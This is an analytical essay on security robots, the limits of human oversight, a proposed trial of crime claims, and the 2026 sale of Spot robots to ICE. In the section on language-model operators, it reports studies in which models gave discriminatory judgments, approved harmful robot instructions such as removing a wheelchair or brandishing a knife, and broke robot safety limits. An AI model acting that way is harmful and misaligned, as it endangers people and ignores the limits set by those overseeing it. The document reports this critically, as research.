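Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, argues that rules requiring human oversight can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and identified two problems. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies require, since they often defer to bad advice and override good advice. The policies also legitimise flawed tools, because an agency can answer criticism of its software by pointing to the person who makes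 the final decision. That person may take the blame if something goes wrong.

Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification before the agency could go ahead.

The best reply is that reviewers can be good at catching errors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about each family, which probably helped. The security department at Kenwood also recognised the mistake.

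Green's first point is therefore too strong as a general rule. Reviewers seem to do best when they have information the software lacks and enough time to use it. A guard looking at a clear picture of a crisp packet meets those conditions more easily than a driver travelling at 74 mph. Green's second point is stronger. Even a useful human check can be a poor reason to buy software that produces twenty false alarms for every real one, because the check will sometimes fail and the software determines how often it is needed.

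Dinner's reassurance that people control his robots is the kind of argument Green warns about. It may well be true, but residents would learn more from the number of alerts his operators review each hour, how many they dismiss and how often police find nothing. Green's remedy is harder to apply to private property because he wrote about government agencies, and a landlord has no duty to justify a security contract to the public.

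### What the companies claim and what a trial would measure

Undaunted says its robots prevent crime. According to iDNES.cz, Dinner claimed that burglaries at 445 Cleveland had stopped, car thefts had fallen by 75% and car break-ins had fallen by 65%. Cabello told WSB-TV that the complex was 99.5% occupied, and a tenant said she felt safer and no longer heard gunshots.

The percentages come from the seller, and they are hard to interpret without the number of crimes. In a complex of 200 flats, a 75% fall could mean that car thefts went from four to one. If the risk had not changed and the five thefts were spread at random over two equal periods, the second period would have one or none about 19% of the time.

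Landlords also tend to buy security after a bad spell, when crime would often have fallen anyway. GE Lofts got its robots in January, two months after six men, some of them armed, went through every car in its car park. Properties are also often only 40% to 60% full when they sign up, Dinner told 97.1 The River. Filling the empty flats adds cars to steal but also people who might notice a thief, so a landlord cannot tell from crime counts alone what the robots contributed.

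Police statements support the narrower claim that the robots can help catch people. In DeKalb County, next to Atlanta, a robot photographed a man wanted over a shooting that killed two people on 2 July 2026. The company gave police a close-up of his face, and police later arrested a suspect. The Drew Drive arrest shows that an operator can direct officers to someone. It is weaker evidence for Dinner's claim that the system stops crimes before they happen, since, according to Urbanize Atlanta, the thieves had already got into at least one car.

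Equipment World's *DroneDog Security Robot Patrols Your Jobsites So You Don’t Have To* reports Asylon's claims that its robots and flying drones have completed more than 250,000 automated missions and that DroneDog has patrolled more than 150,000 miles. At a walking pace of 3 mph, that distance would take 50,000 hours, which is good evidence that the robot can follow a route and recharge itself. Neither figure measures how many intruders the robots found or missed.

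A fair trial would be quite easy to arrange, because Undaunted signs up new properties all the time. The company could take its next 40 customers and draw lots to decide which 20 get robots immediately and which wait six months. Researchers would use police records and surveys of residents to count burglaries per hundred occupied flats and break-ins per hundred parked cars. They would also count crimes in neighbouring streets, in case thieves had moved there. Forty properties might produce too few burglaries for a clear answer, but car break-ins are probably common enough.

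The trial should also include a third group of properties with the same cameras and operators, plus fixed loudspeakers, but no robots. An operator speaking through a fixed loudspeaker might deter thieves just as well. If so, landlords would need only the remote monitoring, not the robot. Laurel Hart of Columbia Residential, one of Undaunted's customers, says that the robots can look behind bushes and into places that other cameras miss. The third group would show how much that helps.

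Researchers would have to measure mistakes as carefully as crimes. They would need to know how often a robot challenged a resident or visitor, how often police came and found nothing, and what happened to the people the officers stopped. Otherwise, if a robot told a tenant to leave his own car park and he did, the company could record him as an intruder the robot had deterred.

### Oversight laws that stop at the landlord's gate

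New York's POST Act and California's AB 481 govern only police. Neither requires a landlord to publish a policy, hold a meeting or report how often a robot confronts someone, and neither applies in Georgia.

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts searches, also binds only the government, as the Supreme Court established in *Burdeau v. McDowell* in 1921. But it does apply to a private company acting as an agent of the police. Undaunted's robot was presumably on its normal rounds when it photographed the DeKalb suspect, so sharing the picture was probably lawful. If detectives had asked the company to send a robot to look through a particular window, a court might well have treated that as a police search.

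Authorised staff in the DeKalb police department's crime centre can also open live video and sound from privately owned robots during certain emergency calls, according to WSB-TV's *DeKalb County Police use security robots to assist in murder investigations* (2026). The department says it does not monitor the robots continuously and that its own policy and audits govern access. These limits are useful, but the department sets them itself. They also concern live access, whereas Dinner described handing over the photograph simply because the police asked whether the company had seen someone matching a description.

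This arrangement lets police benefit from a robot fleet without buying one, and so without the public process a purchase might involve. California's law may be harder to avoid this way, because it also covers agreements to collaborate in using such equipment. It is debatable whether watching a private robot's video counts as collaboration.

Tenants still have some protection, because landlords and security companies can be liable for negligence and states license security companies. But American standards are hard to enforce against an operator in Bogotá, and lawsuits are slow and expensive. Undaunted also concentrates on affordable housing, where tenants who dislike the robots may have nowhere else to live. A county could address many of these problems by requiring its police to publish any agreement to use private robots and to count the calls that result.

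### Why people let a robot in

A security robot also depends on how people react to it, and they may trust it too readily. Booth and colleagues tested this at Harvard University in *Piggybacking Robots* (2017). They placed a wheeled robot outside student dormitories with card-access doors. A researcher controlled it remotely as it asked passers-by to let it in.

| People asked | Robot's request | Number who helped |
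| --- | --- | --- |
| Individuals | To leave the building | 4 of 10 |
| Individuals | To enter | 3 of 16 |
| Groups | To enter | 10 of 14 groups |
| Individuals | To enter, posing as a food delivery robot | 16 of 21 |

Fifteen people recognised that the robot might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them opened the door anyway.

The samples are small, and students at one university may be more relaxed about robots than other people are. A result of 13 out of 15 is consistent with a true proportion of anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The effect of the disguise is harder to dismiss, since giving the robot a believable reason to be there raised the proportion of individuals who helped it from 19% to 76%. Tenants who see a security robot every night might open a gate for any machine that looks like it, including one that a burglar controls.

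The experiment did not test whether people obey a robot's orders, which matters more on an ordinary night in Atlanta. The teenagers in WSB-TV's footage did, but they had reason to run. Researchers could test innocent people's reactions by having a robot challenge volunteers who had permission to be on the property, and recording how many left, argued or asked to speak to a person.

### Replacing the operator with a language model

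Operators probably account for much of a monitoring service's cost, so companies have a reason to let software do more of the operators' work. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Hundt et al., 2025) reports tests of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on decisions a robot might have to make.

In one part of the study, the researchers asked the models to judge people described by characteristics such as nationality, religion or disability, in tasks that included security and rescue. The models gave openly discriminatory answers, such as labelling "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "European" or "able-bodied" people. In the other part, the researchers asked whether harmful instructions were acceptable or feasible for a robot. Every model approved at least one instruction that could cause serious harm. Several accepted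 taking away a person's wheelchair or cane, and some accepted having a robot brandish a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers.

These were written answers, and no robot carried out the instructions. A real product would have other safeguards, and the models are now old. Somewhat later models also did badly on a related Google DeepMind test, described by Eide and Holt (2026) in *ARC*. When the models had to follow safety limits for a particular robot's body, all of them, including GPT-5, broke the limits at least 30% of the time. Newer models may do better, but a company would have to show this for the model it planned to use.

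The study does not show that Undaunted's or Asylon's robots discriminate, because people speak through Undaunted's robots and supervise Asylon's. Human guards can be prejudiced too, but a model could apply the same prejudice at every property that uses it at once. A company could test for this beforehand by showing the model scenes that differ only in the person's apparent race, age or disability.

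### Authorising one robot at one site

Eide and Holt propose that a robot's ability to do a task should not count as permission to do it. Under their scheme, ARC (Autonomous Robotics Compliance), the AI model would be tested first, then an independent body would assess the whole robot, and finally one robot would be authorised to do one kind of task at one site. Their September 2026 preprint has not been peer reviewed, and their company, Wybe Labs, wrote two of its three parts.

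Under this scheme, a DroneDog that had permission to patrol the construction site in Gilbert could not use it to patrol a concert. Permission would start as provisional, under supervision. In the paper's main example, a robot delivering meals in a care home, it becomes "earned" after at least 400 supervised hours with:

- no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours because of the robot's behaviour;
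- correct use of the fallback procedure in at least 98% of cases, which includes moving to a safe position and waiting for a person;
- no unresolved incident involving an injury or near miss.

A robot that later failed to meet its conditions would automatically lose a level of autonomy. This is a sensible way to base authority on evidence from a particular place, and it would have suited Waymo's move onto motorways.

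Eide and Holt acknowledge that their thresholds need work, calling them proposals without empirical validation. The limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours allows a robot one intervention in 400 hours. A robot that needed help twice as often would still pass by luck about 40% of the time. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing with 95% confidence that a robot meets the limit would take about 1,200 hours without an intervention. That is 150 eight-hour nights at each site, which could make the scheme too expensive for a small landlord unless similar sites can share some of the evidence.

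The current version of ARC also fits security robots poorly. Its categories of place are controlled industrial sites, certified institutions and private households, none of which includes an apartment complex's car park. It grades incidents mainly by injury, so handcuffing an innocent person might count as a minor procedural matter. A version for security work would need to set limits on wrongful challenges and mistaken police calls, and each site would need to count both before its robots worked with less supervision.

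## The sale of robot dogs to US immigration enforcement, 2026

On 25 September 2026, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) awarded a contract worth about $1.3 million for four modified Spot robots. A city police force in California would have needed its council's approval, but the state's law doesn't cover federal agencies. Boston Dynamics has defended the sale largely by citing its terms, which prohibit customers from using the robot as a weapon or to harm or intimidate anyone. The protection these terms offer depends on whom they bind and whether the company could detect a breach and act on it.

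### What ICE bought

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, published the plan in August. Its notice describes a "remotely operated robotic capability" for inspecting places that might endanger staff (quoted in Cox, 2026, *ICE Plans to Spends Millions on Boston Dynamics Dog Robots*). The department expected to spend $1 million to $2 million. *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the department did not intend to seek competing bids and listed an Army base in Georgia as the place of performance.

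ICE bought the robots from Radeco, a Connecticut company that adds sensors and radios to Spot and sells the result as Cerberus. Scripps News' *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (2026) reports that the order covers four robots and their accessories, due within six months. The robots carry cameras and detectors for radiation and toxic gas. Cybernews' *Boston Dynamics workers revolt over $1.3 million ICE robot dog deal* also lists thermal imaging, a 30x zoom and an oxygen sensor.

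ICE says it will use the robots to investigate smuggling tunnels at the south-west border and other dangerous places. That is a good use for them, because a tunnel may have unbreathable air or an unsound roof. But the order also includes a five-foot arm that, according to an ICE document, will be able "to see on top of closets, bunk beds, and some crawl spaces". The mention of closets and bunk beds suggests that ICE may also use the robots in smugglers' safe houses, family homes or detention centres.

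Federal records also mention immigration enforcement and the security of detention centres, according to TecnoAndroid's *Boston Dynamics, 300 dipendenti contro i robot Cerberus all'ICE* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *Hundreds of Boston Dynamics Workers Petition to Halt $1.3 Million Spot Robot* reports that officials have called the wording about detention boilerplate. If they are right, the records are a poor guide to what ICE will do.

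It is also unclear how much the robots will do by themselves. The August notice called for remote operation, but UA.News' *Over 300 Boston Dynamics employees oppose ICE deal*, citing Ars Technica, says the documents describe Cerberus as able to repeat autonomous missions with minimal operator intervention. These descriptions can both be accurate, because Spot can patrol a familiar route by itself but would probably need an agent to steer it through an unfamiliar house or tunnel.

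### The employees' petition

Boston Dynamics employees sent their petition to the company's leaders on 8 September, 17 days before the contract, and it became public on 23 October. According to reports, about 300 people signed, roughly a fifth of the company's staff of about 1,400, and about half of them signed anonymously.

The signers argued that the deal would damage the company's reputation and make it harder to recruit and keep staff. They also wrote that they could not be proud of their work if an agency that "brutalizes civilians" used it. Some of those civilians were colleagues, because Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics and agents had detained 475 people, most of them South Korean, at a Hyundai site in Georgia on 4 September 2025.

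Amanda McMaster, then the interim chief executive, replied that the sale was consistent with the company's aim of developing intelligent machines ethically, and asked staff to accept the decision even if they disagreed. A spokesperson, quoted by Euro.cz, argued that a robot that can protect people's lives and health should do so, whatever anyone thinks of the organisation using it. This is a strong argument for using the robots in the tunnels, but a weaker defence of the whole sale because it does not address what else ICE might do with them.

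The company called it "false" to suggest that the robots would support immigrant detentions or deportations. ICE says the main user will be Homeland Security Investigations, its branch for transnational crime, rather than Enforcement and Removal Operations, which handles deportations. This should not reassure the petitioners much. TecnoAndroid's *Boston Dynamics vende cani robot all’ICE, protestano i dipendenti* reports that Homeland Security Investigations led the raid in Georgia and that the government has moved thousands of the branch's agents to immigration work since January 2025.

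Asked about the robots, an ICE spokesperson said that officers need equipment to "safely arrest and remove criminal illegal aliens", according to FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*. The remark was about equipment in general, but it's hard to reconcile with Boston Dynamics' denial.

Employees at Boston Dynamics had stopped an earlier sale. Semafor's *Worker backlash over flash bang grenades sank Boston Dynamics robot deal* describes a plan to supply Spot to a police supplier that wanted the robots to carry flash-bang grenades. A former employee said the company's ethics committee had at first approved the plan. After staff objected at a company-wide meeting, Boston Dynamics withdrew, saying the deal could undermine its pledge against arming robots. ICE's robots carry no weapons, so employees could not hold the company to that pledge this time.

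### What the terms forbid

Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025) prohibits customers from:

- intentionally using Spot to harm or intimidate a person or animal;
- using it as a weapon, or to enable any weapon;
- using it for an illegal or "ultra-hazardous" purpose;
- "unstructured use" in homes.

American police and public safety users must also take a basic training course. Before the first delivery, they must adopt and publish a policy on how they will use Spot. The policy should cover privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weapons, but the company does not dictate its content. A policy that allowed constant surveillance would apparently meet this requirement. A commentary in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, *네 마리에 18억, 미국서 거래된 개의 실체* (2026), points out that surveillance is not on the list of prohibited uses either.

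The ban on weapons is the clearest of these rules, because anyone can see whether a robot is carrying a gun. Intimidation is much harder to prove, because the company prohibits it only when it is intentional. If an agent sends a robot into a bedroom at dawn, the family may be terrified, but the agent can say he was checking for weapons.

"Unstructured use" could be an important limit on searches of homes, but Boston Dynamics' terms don't define it. Los Angeles police have searched a neighbour's flat with a Spot, and police in Massachusetts have used one to corner a gunman. If Boston Dynamics considers those uses acceptable, its bans would still allow ICE to use the robots in many ways.

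### Who is bound when a reseller stands between

The terms apply to "you", meaning the person or entity named on the sales order, which would be Radeco if Boston Dynamics sold the robots to it. The published terms do not require a buyer to impose the same restrictions on its own customers.

ICE may still be bound in some other way. The standard terms prohibit customers from transferring Spot's software, and the robot is useless without it, so Boston Dynamics presumably has a separate arrangement for resellers. The company says the end buyer must follow its rules. But as of 4 November, according to OhmyNews, neither Radeco's terms with ICE nor any ICE policy on using the robots was public. Boston Dynamics or Radeco could settle this by publishing any clause that binds ICE.

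OhmyNews argues that the chain of companies lets each one avoid responsibility, so the agent holding the controller becomes Elish's moral crumple zone. This argument is plausible if a supervisor orders a badly planned search or the robot malfunctions. The argument would not excuse an agent who deliberately used the robot to frighten someone, because he would have had full control of his actions.

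In 2019, Boston Dynamics leased Spot to the Massachusetts State Police instead of selling it, and told the radio station WBUR that this let it keep control over how officers used the robot, according to WNP's *Policja w Massachusetts wykorzystuje robotycznego psa Spot*. A company that owns the robot can ask for it back, but under Boston Dynamics' current terms, the customer owns the hardware from delivery and the company retains ownership only of the software.

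### How anyone would find out

Boston Dynamics' terms give it no right to inspect how a customer uses Spot, and customers do not have to report incidents. The company may use data the robot records, but only to handle support requests and improve its products. An engineer repairing a robot might come across evidence of misuse. Cybernews reports that the company says it has found no violations, but this is weak evidence because the company has no system for finding them.

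There are no reports that ICE has misused these robots, but OhmyNews does not expect ICE to deploy them until around April 2027. DHS has tested a Cerberus in El Paso, Texas, hosted by tactical teams from Homeland Security Investigations. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Evaluates MANET Systems and Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2026) describes exercises in which the robot delivered medical supplies inside a multi-storey building and carried sensors into potentially hazardous places. The evaluators also worked out how to transport it by helicopter. These are sensible tests of the robot's physical abilities, but they have little bearing on the petitioners' concerns.

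Once the robots are in use, the agents and their supervisors will know the most about any misuse. Congress and the department's inspector general can demand records, but they need some reason to ask. People who encounter a robot during a raid could complain or sue, and a court could then order ICE to hand over any footage it has kept. Complaining or suing will be very difficult for someone ICE deports a few days later. If agents search an empty home, the residents may never learn that a robot was there.

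A lack of complaints will not show that ICE agents are following Boston Dynamics' terms unless the agency keeps deployment logs like New York's or publishes reports like those in Los Angeles.

### What Boston Dynamics could do about a breach

If a customer uses Spot as a weapon or to intimidate people, the software licence ends automatically and Boston Dynamics may disable some or all of the robot's functions. The company can also void the warranty, withhold updates, refuse further sales and go to court.

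Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, doubts that the vendor could help anyone during a raid. He told FedScoop that if agents used the robots to corral migrants, the practical checks would be the operator, the network settings the government had chosen and accountability afterwards. He is right that a vendor could hardly intervene in time. If ICE kept the robots off outside networks, the company might be unable to disable them remotely. A remote shutdown could also be dangerous while a robot was handling a suspected bomb.

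Penalties could still deter misuse, since ICE would not want to lose support for robots that cost it about $326,000 each. But to impose them, Boston Dynamics would have to accuse a government customer of misconduct, and it relies partly on income from Spot to pay for its humanoid robots. Under the terms, the company "may" disable a robot but does not have to, and people frightened or hurt by a robot have no right to make it act. However, a customer must cover Boston Dynamics' costs if someone sues over the customer's misuse.

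The company has most influence before delivery. It could refuse to supply the robots, as it did with the flash-bang deal, or withhold them until ICE publishes the policy that the company's terms require of law enforcement users. Anyone could check whether ICE had published it. Rohit Prasad, who became chief executive in early October, could require publication without cancelling the sale. IBTimes Australia found no sign by late October that the company had changed its position.

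### The 2022 pledge and robots from other makers

Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics promised in October 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others to do so. In their open letter, printed in Axios' *Boston Dynamics pledges not to weaponize its robots* (2022), they also promised to review customers' plans "when possible" and to explore technical features that might prevent misuse.

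According to Radio-Canada's *Boston Dynamics et d’autres entreprises signent une lettre contre l’armement des robots*, the companies added that they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and enforce their laws. The pledge therefore gives little guidance on an unarmed robot that helps with arrests. The signatories also acknowledged that their promise alone was not enough and asked lawmakers to prohibit misuse (Siècle Digital, *6 entreprises, dont Boston Dynamics, s'engagent à ne pas militariser leurs robots*, 2022).

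Other manufacturers made no such promise. Siècle Digital cites Ghost Robotics' robot dog as an example of a robot turned into a weapon of war, and DHS worked with the company for more than two years to develop robots for the southern border, according to CBS News' *U.S. tests "robot dogs" to patrol southern border*. DHS has also fitted a Ghost Robotics robot with antennas that can overload a home's network, to disable smart devices that a suspect might have turned into booby traps (404 Media's *DHS Has a DDoS Robot to Disable Internet of Things Booby Traps*). ICE spent about $78,000 on a robot from the Canadian company Icor that can deploy smoke bombs (Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments*, 2025).

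An agency that wants something Boston Dynamics forbids can therefore often buy it elsewhere, so no single manufacturer can decide what all of ICE's robots may do. Boston Dynamics' restrictions can still matter, because a rival's robot may be more expensive or worse on stairs.

A law could cover every manufacturer. In 2023, Massachusetts legislators introduced a bill to ban making, selling or operating armed robots, with exceptions for the military and for bomb disposal. Boston Dynamics, which has its headquarters in the state, supported the bill. It would also have required police to get a warrant before sending a robot anywhere an officer would need a warrant to enter. The legislature did not pass it in its 2023–24 session.

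Even if a state enacted such a law, it would probably have little effect on ICE, because the Constitution limits the states' power to regulate federal agents carrying out federal duties. Congress would have to act, or DHS would have to restrict itself.

### Private terms and public rules

A manufacturer's terms can partly replace public rules. They work fairly well for keeping weapons off robots, because the manufacturer can refuse a sale when a customer asks for a gun mount, and an armed robot is easy to recognise. They may also protect people in places with no other rules on robots. They are much less suitable for deciding whose home an agent may search, what he may record and how long ICE may keep the recordings. Boston Dynamics has no expertise in those questions, and it can change its terms.

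The Fourth Amendment restricts ICE's searches no matter who made the robot, and people can ask a court to enforce it. But it does not require ICE to publish a policy or count its deployments. Congress could add those duties as a condition of ICE's funding. Agents would record each use, including the legal authority for entering a building and whether children were present, and keep the robot's video long enough for someone to complain. The inspector general would check a random sample of the recordings against the logs. Doing this for four robots would cost very little.
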